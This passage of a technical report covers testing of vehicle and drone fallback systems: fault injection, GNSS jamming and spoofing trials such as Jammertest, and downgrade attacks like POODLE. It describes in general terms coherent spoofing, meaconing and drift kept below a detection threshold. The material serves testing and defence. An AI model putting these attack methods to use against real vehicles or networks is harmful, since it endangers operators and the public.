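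A fallback can cause a crash even when the autopilot detects the fault and switches modes correctly, as one ArduPilot bug shows. The drone's inertial sensors failed at the end of a landing, less than two metres above the ground. The autopilot detected the failure and began to fly home using satellite positioning. That is safe at normal height, but satellite altitude is too imprecise for a large change of height near the ground, and the drone crashed. If the autopilot had ignored the failure, it could have completed the landing.

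The tool starts with a fault-free flight, records when the mode changes, and fails each combination of sensors at each change. If the drone survives, the tool also records the mode changes in that flight, including any that the fault caused, and adds further failures there. This lets it test faults that occur while a fallback is already running. To save time, it treats identical backup sensors as interchangeable, which cuts the checks for three compasses from 21 to five. It also stops combining a fault with others once that fault causes a bug by itself.

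Each method had two hours on each of two short flights. The tool found 165 unsafe runs, random injection found five, and Bayesian fault injection, an existing method for self-driving cars, found two. That last figure is weak evidence about the Bayesian method, because the version Taylor and colleagues built needed about ten seconds to evaluate each possible injection and could not get through even one second of flight. When they gave it their own ordering of moments, it found 70. Most of the remaining gap came from take-off, where the tool found 60 unsafe runs and the Bayesian method found 4, and landing, where they found 24 and 1. The two methods were much closer in the middle of a flight.

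One bug can cause many unsafe runs. The 165 unsafe runs led to ten previously unreported bugs, two of which developers had confirmed by publication. The landing bug occurred only if a failure fell within a window of less than four seconds in an 80-second flight, and random injection would have taken nearly ten hours to have a 98% chance of hitting it.

Taylor and colleagues also put five known bugs back into the software, and the tool found each within 21 simulations. One of them appears only when two failsafes coincide. PX4 could handle a lost position or a low battery alone, but the drone flew away when it lost its position and the battery then ran low. The survey drone's rules for a lost link and lost navigation can conflict in a similar way. All the test flights were in calm weather without obstacles, so they would not have exposed a fallback that fails only in wind.

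### Predicting which faults will do harm

Jha and colleagues tested two self-driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, and 5,000 random fault injections over several weeks produced no hazard. The software recalculates its view of the road many times a second, so a brief error soon disappears. Filters smooth out sudden jumps in the commands, and on an empty road even a wrong command may do no harm. Longer errors can be dangerous. In one run, a false throttle command lasted 30 frames and left the car too little time to stop.

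Of the random faults injected into the graphics processor, 7.35% crashed or froze the driving software. Jha and colleagues expected the car's backup systems to handle these cases. These runs are the most useful for testing a fallback because each one requires the fallback to act.

To find dangerous faults faster, Jha and colleagues defined a safety margin:

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

Here *d*_safe is the distance the car can travel without hitting anything, and *d*_stop is the distance it needs to stop. A fault is critical if it changes δ from positive to zero or negative. They then built a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how each variable in the driving software affects the others from one moment to the next, and trained it on simulated drives with and without faults. For each moment of a golden run, they set one variable to a false value, used the network to predict the car's motion,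 and recalculated δ.

In one example, a car is doing 33.5 m/s on a motorway when another vehicle moves into its lane, cutting the margin from 20 metres to 2. If the throttle command jumps from 0.2 to 0.6 at that moment, the car can't brake in time. The same jump a few seconds earlier would probably have been harmless.

Jha and colleagues could inject 41 types of fault at 2,400 moments in each driving scenario, which made 98,400 possible faults. At nine minutes per simulation, trying them all in one scenario would take 615 days. The network selected 561 faults from three scenarios in less than four hours, and simulating those took about 54 hours more. Of these faults, 82% (460) caused a hazard. The hazards clustered in 68 of the 7,200 moments across the three scenarios, and many came just as the car first registered a pedestrian or began to brake. The network found no critical faults in the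 scenario where no vehicle was directly ahead or behind.

The 82% measures how well the network picks faults, not how often the car fails. Nobody knows how many dangerous faults the network missed, since finding out would require the exhaustive search. The network also depends on its training. In the drone experiments, the Bayesian method did badly in modes that lasted only briefly, because its training data held few examples of them, and it missed the PX4 bug with two faults, because the data held no examples of it. A fallback is likely to start in those circumstances, so mode changes are the better guide for testing one, and the network is better suited to long stretches of ordinary driving.

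### Choosing what to break

The kind of fault also matters, and not always in the way the design suggests. Apollo combines cameras with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances, so that each can make up for the other's errors. Tian and colleagues modelled 16 camera faults and eight LiDAR faults, tried each in 100 simulated scenarios, and repeated the experiment ten times. A search program adjusted the details of each fault, such as the length and angle of rain streaks on a lens, and kept the versions that brought the car closest to a collision or furthest from the path it took without faults.

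Misaligning the camera caused an average of 0.6 safety violations per 100 scenarios, while misaligning the LiDAR caused 95. The LiDAR can evidently compensate for the camera much better than the reverse. A broken camera lens caused 34.2 violations per 100 scenarios, and mist on the lens caused 0.2. Some faults mattered only in particular places. When the camera's colours shifted towards red, the car mistook green traffic lights for red and stopped. When they shifted towards yellow, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove on.

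The result also depends on how well the fault model describes the sensor. Tian and colleagues compared their detailed models with a simpler, existing set of data corruptions, using the same scenarios and search. For misaligned sensors, the existing set produced 52.5 violations and their own models produced 95.9. A tester using only the simpler set would have thought the car about twice as tolerant of misalignment as a tester using the detailed models would.

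A vehicle can fail its mission because its commands are wrong, even when its sensors work. Tsai and Hariri injected faults into the commands that tell a simulated car where to go, so that it skipped a required checkpoint, entered a forbidden area or wasted so much of its fuel budget that it could not finish. They compared several monitors over 108 runs each. Monitors that checked only for dangers such as collisions detected none of these faults, because the car was still driving safely. A monitor that checked whether the car was currently breaking a mission rule detected 41% of the faults, but the mission success rate stayed at 44%, the same as with no monitor, because it usually intervened too late. When the monitor predicted the rest of the mission and rejected bad commands in advance, detection rose to 59% and mission success to 73%.

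The monitor with a 41% detection rate shows why testers should report detection and successful fallback separately.

*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, 2026) uses a language model to write fault-injection tests for hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which the car's real computer drives through a simulated world. The model receives an ordinary driving scenario and a description of the fault's type, timing and severity, and writes a program that combines them. Yuan and Kurdahi trained it on 600 corrected examples and held back 200 other combinations of scenario and fault. For one of their two driving systems, 96% of the new tests compiled and 93% of those ran, so about 89% were usable, up from about 55% before training.

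They estimate that preparation falls from 12 hours to ten minutes per fault type. For a campaign of 20 fault types and 1,000 runs, the total falls only from 440 hours to 203, because the runs themselves still take 200. The generated tests were also sometimes easier than the handwritten ones. When the camera lost 10% of its frames, the car overtook in 62% of the generated tests and 55% of the handwritten ones. If a maker replaces handwritten tests with generated ones, a higher score may therefore not mean that the car has improved.

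### How the number of cases grows

Coverage is the share of possible cases that the tests include. Code coverage is the share of lines in the failure-handling software that have run at least once, and a determined developer can get it close to 100%. Fault coverage is much harder to achieve, because a full test would have to inject every fault at every moment and in combination with every other fault.

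Suppose the survey drone has seven sensors, flies for ten minutes, reads each sensor 1,000 times a second and changes flight mode eight times. If each sensor can fail once, at its own moment, and each simulation takes ten minutes, the numbers are as follows:

| Sensors that fail | Cases if they can fail at any reading | Cases at the eight mode changes only | Simulation time for the mode changes |
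|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2 million | 56 | 9 hours |
| 2 | 7.6 trillion | 1,344 | 9 days |
| 3 | 7.6 × 10¹⁸ | 17,920 | 4 months |

These figures assume that every failure is total and permanent. With five durations and five severities for each fault, the 1,344 pairs become 840,000, which one computer would need 16 years to run. More computers would shorten that, but each fault added to a combination multiplies the work again.

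The failures that Yuan and colleagues studied suggest how many events a tester needs to combine. Of the 198 failures, 77% needed more than one event, but 90% needed no more than three. Order mattered in 88% of the failures with several events, so a tester should try a lost link before lost navigation as well as after it. About three-quarters of the failures happened every time the right events occurred in the right order. The rest also depended on timing, some of it deep inside the software where a tester has little control. Although the systems ran on large clusters, three machines were enough to reproduce 98% of the failures.

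Some of these events were ordinary actions, such as starting a service or writing a file, so a failure with three events may contain just one fault. For the drone, cutting the satellite signal while the aircraft is turning and saving a photograph may therefore be a more useful test than failing three sensors in level flight. It is also uncertain whether drones fail in as few steps as databases.

Another way to limit the number of pairs is to test only faults with a shared cause. Tian and colleagues combine camera overexposure with LiDAR interference, since strong light produces both. This makes sense for accidents, but it would miss combinations that an attacker arranges, as well as the PX4 bug, in which the battery and position faults need not share a cause.

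If failing the gyroscope crashes the drone, Taylor and colleagues' tool skips the test that fails the gyroscope and the compass together at that moment. After fixing each bug, the developers need to run the combinations that the tool skipped because of it. Even complete coverage would not give the probability of failure on demand unless the tester also weighted the results by the operational profile.

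### What an injected fault leaves out

The main objection to fault injection, which AWS raised about simulated memory faults, is that real failures bring other problems with them. In the test that Gutmann describes, the error-handling code can still open a file, write a log entry and ask for more memory, all of which might fail on a computer that had really run out. The Linux settings partly reproduce this by making requests fail repeatedly with a chosen probability, but the rest of the computer still works normally. On the drone, software can delete the satellite position instantly. When a drone approaches a real jammer, its position may jump about for some time before it disappears, and the autopilot may build those jumps into its own estimate.

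Lanzaro, Natella and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Study of Injected versus Actual Interface Errors*, measured some of the effects that simple fault injection omits. They made small changes to the code of three widely used software libraries, imitating types of bug that engineers had found in deployed software. They then ran each library with and without the changes and compared everything it wrote to memory that the main program could see. When a faulty library returned an error code, it had almost always corrupted data too. The damage was also more extensive than the single bits or bytes that many injection tools change. A test that injects only the error code is therefore too mild, and they recommend injecting the code and the corrupted data together.

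The same criticism applies to drone tests in which a sensor stops and reports that it has failed. A failing gyroscope might send false readings for a second before it stops, so the fallback could start with a wrong estimate of the drone's attitude.

The "actual" errors in that study came from deliberate changes to the code, not from programmers' accidental bugs. Lanzaro and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 12 real faults with 24 such changes, in which the errors from both spread through the program in overlapping ways, but it covered only one small program. A bug that ordinary tests would catch is unlikely to reach users, so Natella proposes, in a doctoral thesis, injecting faults in the parts of the code where they are most likely to escape testing.

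How realistic an injected fault must be depends on the purpose of the test. An artificial fault can still expose a real bug, as the clean sensor failures did with the ten drone bugs. But if the purpose is to estimate how often the fallback fails, unrealistic faults can bias the estimate in either direction. A clean failure may be easier to survive than a messy one, and a wildly wrong reading may be easier to detect than a slightly wrong one, so both can make the fallback look too good. Jha and colleagues limited their changes to doubling or halving quantities such as speed and position, because the software might have recognised anything larger as an error. Injecting only faults that nothing could detect, however, will make the fallback look worse than it is.

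Tian and colleagues checked some of their simulated faults on a real car. They covered parts of the camera lens with paper, scattered confetti on it, turned and shifted the LiDAR, and shone a powerful torch at both sensors. For each fault, they replayed five sets of ten scenarios in which the simulated car had behaved unsafely, with cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, the real car also behaved unsafely in 60% of the scenarios with a partly covered lens, 62% with confetti, about 80% with a misplaced LiDAR and 92% with strong light.

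Most of the simulated dangers were therefore real, though about four in ten of those from camera faults did not recur. But Tian and colleagues replayed only scenarios that the car had failed in simulation, so they could not find dangers that the simulator had missed, which matter more to someone who wants to claim that a fallback is safe.

A drone maker can look for both kinds of error by repeating a sample of the simpler tests, including both passes and failures, under more realistic conditions. Suppose the drone switches to its camera two seconds after software deletes the satellite position, but eight seconds after radio noise enters the receiver through a cable. The extra six seconds come from the receiver and the detection software, which the simpler test bypassed, and the maker can add that delay to the remaining simulations. The cable carries noise only to the receiver, so the maker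 also needs open-air tests to find out how the same jamming affects the antenna, the radio link and everything else on board.

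## Tests under real jamming and attack

Few places permit testers to jam a drone in the open air, so makers do most of their testing in less realistic ways.

### From simulation to a live opponent

The table lists six kinds of test, from the most controlled to the most realistic:

| Kind of test | What it reproduces | What it leaves out | Control and repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | The drone's software and a model of its flight | The receiver, the antenna and anything missing from the model | Thousands of cheap runs under full control |
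| Hardware in the loop | The real receiver or autopilot, with signals arriving by cable | The antenna, the terrain and side effects on other equipment | High, though real hardware varies a little between runs |
| Replay of recorded interference | Real interference with all its irregularities | Any change in the signal when the drone moves | The same signal every time, but only attacks that somebody has recorded |
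| Mixed live and simulated | Real flight, vibration and weather | The effect of radio noise on the aircraft | Full control of the attack, none of the weather |
| Open-air transmission | Interference that reaches the antenna and everything else on board | An attacker who adapts | Few runs, with weather and stray signals that vary |
| Exercise with a live opponent | An attacker who adapts, and people under pressure | Attackers with other skills and equipment | The lowest, since nobody can repeat the same contest |

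Mendes and Margreiter (2025), in *Robust GNSS Systems for Automated Mobility*, describe a laboratory at the German test company IABG that covers the second and third rows. Engineers there generate artificial satellite signals, including the delays and reflections that affect real signals in transit, and add jamming or spoofing of a chosen strength. They can also record signals outdoors and replay them unchanged or with a modified attack. This lets them expose two receivers, or two versions of the same software, to an identical attack.

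A recording of jamming contains only what one antenna received along one path. If the survey drone's fallback makes it drift away from a jammer, the replayed noise does not fade as real noise would. Replay is therefore better for testing whether the drone detects interference than for testing how it flies afterwards.

*A real/fast-time simulator for impact assessment of spoofing & jamming attacks* (2024) combined a real flight with simulated attacks. A real receiver on a modified light aircraft collected satellite signals in flight, while an onboard computer simulated the effect of a transmitter on a roof near the flight path, with about three minutes of spoofing and just over two of jamming. The computer had no part in controlling the aircraft, so the test was safe but could not show how the aircraft would fly on bad data. A drone maker could test that by letting the simulated attack reach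 the autopilot over an empty field, with a safety pilot ready to take over.

### Why jamming outdoors is usually illegal

Mendes and Margreiter report that microwatt-range transmitters can make a receiver lose its satellites from about 100 metres away. In open space, a jammer's range grows with the square root of its power, so a jammer a million times stronger, at around one watt, could have the same effect 100 km away on anything in its line of sight, such as an airliner.

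Most countries allow ground transmitters in the satellite navigation bands only in very special circumstances, mainly military exercises, according to *Jammertest* (2026), a paper by the organisers of Norway's annual jamming trials. The Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023) explains that Norwegian law permits exceptions only for the armed forces and the police, and they need a frequency licence. For the 2022 trials, the defence research establishment, FFI, held the licence and let the other organisers transmit under it. IABG has permission from Germany's network regulator to transmit controlled interference on its own campus.

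These limits leave researchers short of field data. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (Marata, Jaramillo-Civill and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shortage significantly holds back the development of more resilient receivers. Much of the testing that does happen stays secret. The receiver maker Septentrio regularly attends live jamming tests, and its *Most resilient GNSS receiver* describes most of them as classified.

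### Jammertest

The main exception is Jammertest, a week of open-air jamming and spoofing that Norwegian authorities hold each September on the island of Andøya, about 300 km north of the Arctic Circle. It grew out of a small pilot in 2021 and discussions between government agencies, and the first full event was held in 2022.

The terrain makes these tests possible. Most transmissions take place around the village of Bleik, where a ridge with peaks above 400 metres surrounds the site on three sides. Morrison, Sokolova and colleagues (2023) explain in *Jammertest 2022* that the ridge keeps the signals away from the mainland and much of the surrounding airspace. The nearest land to the west is the island of Jan Mayen, about 1,000 km away. Residents are also used to disruption because Andøya has a rocket range.

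The organisers use four areas. In the main one, at Bleik, they operate a high-power jammer, rebroadcast satellite signals and do their most advanced spoofing. In the second, they arrange small jammers in circles or fly them on drones. The third is a road where vehicles drive in convoy, with a jammer or spoofer inside or outside the group. At the fourth, the local airport, they jam aeroplanes, helicopters and fixed-wing drones making instrument approaches to a working runway.

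The main jammer can transmit on eight channels at once. It sends a steady tone, a tone that sweeps across the band, or a noise-like signal that fills it. In some tests the organisers raise the power in steps, starting at about two billionths of a watt in 2022, so that participants can see at what power their receivers begin to fail. A "pyramid" test shows how a receiver falls back from one set of satellites to another. The organisers jam one satellite signal, add others one at a time, and then stop jamming them in reverse order. The communications authority also brings small jammers that anyone can buy online, including some that plug into a car's lighter socket.

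Rebroadcasting real satellite signals is called meaconing. The organisers put receiving antennas behind the ridge and send the signals through fibre-optic cable to a transmitter on the village side. The ridge prevents the transmitter from feeding back into the receiving antennas. Receivers that accept the stronger, rebroadcast signals calculate the position of the antenna behind the ridge instead of their own.

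The tests use either incoherent or coherent spoofing. In incoherent spoofing, the false satellites do not match the ones the receiver has just been tracking, so a receiver that checks for sudden changes can detect the attack. Coherent spoofing aligns the false signals with the real ones so closely that the receiver registers only a slight shift. To align them, the organisers synchronise their spoofer with a rubidium atomic clock and an undisturbed satellite signal carried by fibre from a remote site.

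Before each event, the organisers publish a catalogue of tests and a plan of what they will transmit, where and when. Afterwards they publish logs, including any departures from the plan, so participants can match odd behaviour in their data to the signal being transmitted at the time. Participants may publish whatever they record. According to FFI's *The invisible war*, the 2025 schedule was 70 pages long, and 360 engineers came from 120 companies and 21 countries. *Making a Good Thing Better* reports just over 200 participants from 19 countries in 2023.

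### What happened to the equipment

The pyramid tests in 2022 came closest to a direct test of a fallback. Almost all the receivers that Morrison and colleagues observed could fall back to the remaining satellites and keep reporting a position. However, some receivers' clocks began to drift rapidly when the organisers jammed the satellite system they used as their time reference, even though their other outputs continued. A tester who checked only the position would have missed this fault. The Norwegian Communications Authority reports that some receivers could use the unjammed systems only if they could still receive at least one GPS satellite.

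Equipment often failed as interference began or ended. According to the authority, many protective measures were suited to conditions with either interference or no interference, and did not work well in the transition between them. Some receivers recovered almost immediately after an attack, others took minutes, and a few needed a restart. Morrison and colleagues found that more than 40 minutes after one spoofing test, a high-end receiver was tracking only a handful of satellites and reporting an altitude that was 1,500 metres too high and still rising. Testers would have missed this error if they had stopped recording when the transmitter was turned off, and a recovery rule that accepted any available position would have let the receiver guide a drone again.

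Expensive equipment was not always more robust. A navigation system with a ring laser gyroscope, a very precise motion sensor, built up an error of about a kilometre under jamming and did not recover until someone restarted it. A car's navigation system with cheap motion sensors kept its correct position under spoofing. Morrison and colleagues suspect that the car system could recognise when it was standing still, while the other system, meant for aircraft, may not have had that check. If so, the comparison is a poor guide to how either system performs while moving.

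Low-cost receivers also tended to keep reporting positions under jamming that made high-end receivers stop. The position from one low-cost receiver was eventually wrong by hundreds of metres, but its uncertainty estimate grew enough to cover the error. A drone could start its fallback in time only if it monitored this estimate.

Some failures were unrelated to satellite reception. Several participants used receivers that need correction data sent by radio to achieve high precision. In at least one model, the satellite measurements were good enough, but the jammers disrupted the 2.4 GHz Wi-Fi link that delivered the corrections. Cheap jammers apparently leak noise outside the bands they are meant to block, so one could disrupt the survey drone's radio link and satellite navigation together.

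Incoherent spoofing had little effect without jamming, but coherent spoofing captured nearly every receiver that lacked special protection. Many phones withstood incoherent spoofing as long as they could get assistance data from the mobile network, but coherent spoofing deceived them immediately, even with that data.

In 2024, Marata and colleagues recorded how an affordable receiver responded as the organisers of a test raised a spoofer's power every three minutes. Once the power passed 0.1 watts, the receiver's clock jumped by five hours and its position by more than 250 km. It returned to normal soon after the spoofing stopped. Jumps this large are easy to detect. TechSpot (2026) describes another 2024 test, in which the organisers strengthened a false signal gradually over about 40 minutes. This sort of attack may never trigger a backup.

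The low-cost detector that Kriezis and colleagues tested in 2024 correctly identified whether interference was present more than 99% of the time, but had more trouble telling which kind it was. During meaconing, it correctly reported spoofing only 53% to 67% of the time when it used signals from a satellite that stays fixed in the sky, and almost never when it used ordinary GPS satellites. Some of these errors were not dangerous, because in two of the seven meaconing tests the receiver never locked on to the false signals and the attack effectively jammed it. Even so, a drone with separate responses to jamming and spoofing would often have chosen the wrong one.

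Results for one receiver may not apply to another. FFI filmed four receivers during the same spoofing attack in 2025. One showed movement out to sea, another a position on a mountain and a third a position in a marsh, while the fourth correctly showed no movement.

The main public result from 2026 is a test of a defence against spoofing. On 16 September, five satellites of Europe's Galileo system broadcast a new encrypted signal for two hours. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) reports that receivers on Andøya and in the agency's Dutch laboratory used it to calculate their positions, and that the signal remained reliable under spoofing. Encryption makes the signal hard to imitate, but it does not stop meaconing on its own, because a rebroadcast signal carries the genuine code. The trial was enough to establish that the method works, but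 too small to measure how often it would fail. ESA helped to design the service, which still has to go through validation in 2027.

The European Space Agency also tested a possible fallback for satellite navigation. Two demonstration satellites in low orbit, called Celeste, passed over Andøya during the 2026 event. Preliminary results in ESA's *Jammertest pumps up the jam in Norway* (2026) indicate that receivers could pick up their signals during interference.

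### Limits of an announced test

The organisers of Jammertest publish the schedule in advance and announce the start and end of each test over FM radio. This improves safety and makes the data easier to interpret, but it means that participants don't have to notice an attack unprompted. An operator who has just heard the announcement will not mistake a spoofed position for a real one. Makers can also prepare their equipment for the published signals.

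Nobody can calculate a failure rate across all the equipment at Jammertest, because the organisers do not collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on them to publish what they find. A maker whose receiver did badly has little reason to publish its results. The receiver maker u-blox describes its aims in 2025 as demonstrating its leadership in secure positioning and looking for improvements. The 2022 findings are more useful because they include failures and come mostly from researchers and officials with no receiver to sell. However, those accounts leave many products unnamed, so a buyer often cannot tell which to avoid.

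The organisers of Jammertest would like makers to advertise that their products survived the event. But the event's head, Tomas Levin, says in ESA's *Navigating through interference at Jammertest* (2025) that the goal is to knock out every receiver at some point during the week. A claim of survival therefore means little unless the maker specifies which transmissions the product faced, at what distance, and what counted as survival. Buyers can at least check the maker's account against the public catalogue and logs.

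The number of trials is small too. If a fallback had worked in all seven meaconing tests that Kriezis and colleagues recorded, and the tests had been independent, the result would have ruled out only failure probabilities above about 35%. Stray signals can also complicate the trials. In the three minutes before one test in 2022, monitoring equipment picked up three unplanned signals, one of them probably from a passing car.

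Jammertest's main advantage over a one-off trial is that it happens every year, so a maker can find a weakness one September, fix it, and test the fix against the same signals the next year. ESA did this with prototype monitoring stations for its European navigation service, which it first tested in 2025 and brought back with upgraded receivers in 2026.

### Shortfalls at military ranges

Armed forces have legal exceptions and large areas of land, but they also struggle to reproduce a serious attack. US defence rules call for operationally realistic tests, yet *Test and Evaluation Resources*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), reports that no US range has enough GPS, radar and data-link jammers, or enough different kinds, to imitate those of a major military rival. The ranges also have trouble running frequent GPS jamming and spoofing at several sites at once, partly because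 of civil aviation rules.

The ranges also lack mobile equipment to record the many radio signals present in a test, and the quality of aircraft position records varies, sometimes between aircraft in the same test. According to DOT&E, poor instruments often prevent engineers from finding out why a system performed badly. If a fallback fails, they may not know whether the jamming was stronger than planned, the trigger came late or the position record was wrong. IABG avoids part of this problem on its much smaller site by tracking vehicles with fixed laser scanners, which are accurate to within 2 cm and do not depend on satellites.

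Simulation cannot easily fill the gap, because rivals' weapons are changing faster than US engineers can build accurate models of them. Recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that intelligence agencies had validated.

### Exercises with a live opponent

Unlike a fixed schedule of transmissions, a human opponent can respond to what a drone does. At Jammertest, a Finnish team drives a car full of transmitters in a convoy and tries to disable the navigation of the vehicles around it. Miikka Raninen, a team member, told FFI that they tailor their signals to the participants' equipment.

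In late 2023, Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic ground vehicles at a test site in South Australia. Nextgov's *US and allies test robotic vehicles in electronic warfare environments* (2024) reports that the scientists used electronic warfare and attacks on optical sensors, positioning and timing. This combination is a harder test of a fallback than satellite jamming alone, because a camera that should take over from satellite navigation may be attacked too. Officials described the trial as a success, but Nextgov gives no failure rates.

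Some exercises test a whole organisation's fallback. After a total blackout, grid operators need to carry out a black start, in which they start a few generators without outside power and use them to restart the rest. Operators cannot black out a region for practice, so the US defence research agency DARPA ran exercises on an isolated grid on Plum Island, off Long Island, as part of its RADICS programme. In November 2018, utility staff and security researchers there had to restore power while a team playing the attackers interfered with the grid's systems.

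An exercise like this can expose problems that equipment tests would miss, such as a crew that trusts a false reading or two teams that cannot contact each other. It also tests the fallback when its users cannot rely on their usual tools. But each run depends on the people and the opponent involved, and both sides learn from it, so a second run is a different test. A handful of exercises cannot provide a probability of failure on demand. They are better for finding weaknesses that the organisation can fix and then test separately.

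### Using live tests to check the simulator

Live tests are too few to measure a low failure probability, but a maker can use them to check a simulator, then run the simulator the thousands of times that the estimate needs. Preparations for Jammertest in 2022 showed why the check is necessary. The organisers set their spoofing power in a laboratory, but on site no receiver accepted the false signals until they raised the power by 20 dB, a factor of 100. Morrison and colleagues think a different cable explains only part of the gap. A simulator with the laboratory's setting would have made the receivers look far easier to spoof than they were.

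A maker can check a simulator with fewer flights by comparing measurements as well as successes and failures. Suppose the survey drone makes 30 landings under real jamming and all of them succeed. If the landings are independent, these results rule out only failure probabilities above about 10%. But the maker can also measure how far the drone drifted on each landing. Say the simulator predicted an average drift of 1.5 metres, and individual landings vary by about 0.5 metres. The average of 30 landings then has a standard error of about 0.09 metres, so a measured average of 2 metres would reveal a clear error in the simulator even though no landing failed.

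The maker should record the simulator's predictions before the flights and set aside some of the live data for testing. If engineers adjust a simulator until it matches 30 landings, its agreement with those landings proves little, and they need new ones to test it. Kriezis and colleagues, for example, set their detector's thresholds using data from California and then tested it in Norway, which revealed the weakness in identifying spoofing.

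Mendes and Margreiter describe a system that links outdoor trials with simulation. IABG stores the sensor data, vehicle movements and interference settings from each outdoor trial in one synchronised database. Engineers can then repeat the trial in software with a stronger jammer or a different attack, without transmitting again. They rely more on the simulator's model as they move further from the original trial conditions. For example, thirty accurate predictions over dry fields in daylight would not validate the simulator for flights over water at dusk. The maker should use its limited live flights where the simulator predicts a narrow margin or where its model of the sensors is least certain.

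Recordings make each live test useful for longer. At Jammertest in 2025, ESA collected more than 100 terabytes of data, which its laboratory can now replay to new equipment. A drone maker could replay recorded attacks to the receiver after every software update, and run new open-air tests when the antenna, radio or airframe changes.

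## Attackers who start, prevent or end the fallback

Most of the tests so far measure how a fallback performs under interference that the testers chose. An attacker will choose different interference, and can target the switch between modes as well as the fallback itself. The attacker might start the fallback when the system doesn't need it, prevent it from starting when the system needs it, or end it too early.

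### Forcing a system into its weaker mode

If the fallback is weaker than the normal mode, an attacker gains by forcing the system into it. Web encryption is a well-documented example. A browser and a website protect their traffic with a protocol called TLS. They start each connection with a handshake, in which they agree on the newest version that both support. In 2014, some old servers still handled this negotiation badly, so many browsers had a fallback. If a handshake failed, the browser tried again with an older version, if necessary down to SSL 3.0, the obsolete predecessor of TLS.

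Möller, Duong and Kotowicz pointed out in *This POODLE Bites* (2014) that an attacker who controls the network between a browser and a server, for example by running a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot, can make their handshakes fail. By blocking every attempt to use a newer protocol version, the attacker can force even a modern browser and server down to SSL 3.0.

SSL 3.0 can encrypt data in fixed-size blocks, with padding to fill the last one, but its integrity check does not cover the padding. In the POODLE attack, a malicious web page makes the victim's browser send many requests to another site, each containing the secret cookie that keeps the user logged in. The attacker adjusts the length of the requests so that the last block is all padding and an unknown byte of the cookie falls at the end of an earlier block. The attacker then replaces the last block with a copy of that earlier block. The server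 accepts the altered message about once in 256 attempts, and the attacker can then work out the byte. Recovering a 16-byte cookie takes about 4,096 requests.

Ristic (2014) argued that POODLE would have been less serious if attackers had not been able to force the downgrade. Up-to-date browsers and servers did not need the flawed mode to communicate with each other, but attackers could make them use it by triggering the fallback.

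The simplest remedy is to turn SSL 3.0 off. For sites that still needed it, *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015) specified a signal that the browser adds whenever it retries with an older version. If the server supports a newer version than the browser is offering, it refuses the connection, because two modern parties should not have needed the fallback. An old server ignores the signal and connects as before. The attacker can still make the handshake fail, but can no longer make an updated browser and server connect using the older version.

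The signal works only if both sides support it. A refusal does not prove an attack, because a network glitch can also cause a needless retry. In that case the browser should try the newest version again. The signal can also block a fallback that a user needs. If a website runs on several servers and its owner updates only some of them, an old server may fail on the newest version, and an updated one may then refuse the retry. Moeller and Langley therefore recommend updating all the servers before turning on the new version. The internet's standards body formally retired SSL 3.0 in June 2015, according to the security company Invicti, and Moeller and Langley's standard is now obsolete too.

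Testers of this kind of fallback should block handshakes between two modern parties to check that they refuse to downgrade, and connect to a truly old server to check that the fallback still works. The survey drone has no second party to confirm that it needs its fallback, so a thief with a jammer can make it land in the wrong field. The thief then succeeds even if the drone lands perfectly.

### The disputed capture of an American drone

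An attacker might also force a fallback because its inputs are easier to falsify. In December 2011, Iran showed a nearly intact RQ-170 Sentinel, an American stealth surveillance drone, on television. How Iran obtained it is disputed. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*, an unnamed engineer claimed that Iranian specialists had jammed the drone's communications, forcing it onto autopilot, and then sent false GPS signals that made it land in Iran as if at its home base in Afghanistan. The engineer attributed the damage to the drone's underside to a difference of a few metres in altitude between the two places.

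US officials blamed a malfunction but could not explain how Iran had acquired the drone intact. One told Fox News that the Iranian claim was "ludicrous". Goldsmith also doubted the story in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011). *Iran's Alleged Drone Hack* (2011), from navigation researcher Todd Humphreys's university laboratory, quotes a WIRED article that described the hijacking as plausible but far harder than Iran suggested.

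Much depends on whether the drone used civilian GPS signals or the encrypted military ones, which are much harder to imitate. Humphreys told Good Morning America that he could not say for sure, and doubted that his own team could hijack a military drone. UT Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* describes how his team had repeatedly taken over the satellite navigation of a small civilian drone at White Sands, New Mexico.

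The sequence in the engineer's account is worth testing on any drone, though the evidence doesn't support firm conclusions about the RQ-170. Cutting the radio link and spoofing the position in separate trials won't show what happens when the pilot can't notice or correct the false position because the link is down.

### Keeping the trigger from firing

A spoofer who wants to steer a drone may have to keep its fallback from starting. A trigger that compares sensors has to tolerate some disagreement between them, and the spoofer can stay within that tolerance. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) notes that most defences for single drones ignore shifts of up to 10 metres, which look like ordinary GPS error. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* points out that a slow enough shift resembles natural drift.

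A designer can work out part of this weakness before any test. *Cross-Layer Reliability Assessment of Learning-Enabled UAV Navigation through Adversarial Edge-Case Discovery* (2026) shows that the disagreement a drone's monitor can register is at most the sum of the largest error in the drone's own estimate and the largest disturbance to the satellite measurement. If these are 2 metres and 1 metre, the disagreement cannot exceed 3 metres, so a trigger set at 4 metres will never fire.

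Bhatti and Humphreys argue in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals* that backups for satellite navigation at sea suit obvious faults and are likely to fail against deliberate deception. One of their examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which lost its GPS signal in 1995 when an antenna cable came loose. The navigation unit fell back to estimating the position from compass and speed, but the crew did not notice the change. The ship was 31 km off its track when it ran aground near Nantucket. Manufacturers then made signal loss more obvious, and a second GPS unit became standard. Neither change helps against spoofing, because the signal never disappears and both units receive the same false one.

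In June 2013, Humphreys' team tested this on a 65-metre yacht off Italy, with the owner's permission. They transmitted GPS signals slightly stronger than the real ones and slowly moved the false position to starboard. MarineLink's *GPS Spoofing and the Potential Perils to Ships at Sea* describes how the autopilot steered to port to compensate, which took the yacht off course. According to UT Austin, this kind of spoofing sets off no alarms on a ship's navigation equipment.

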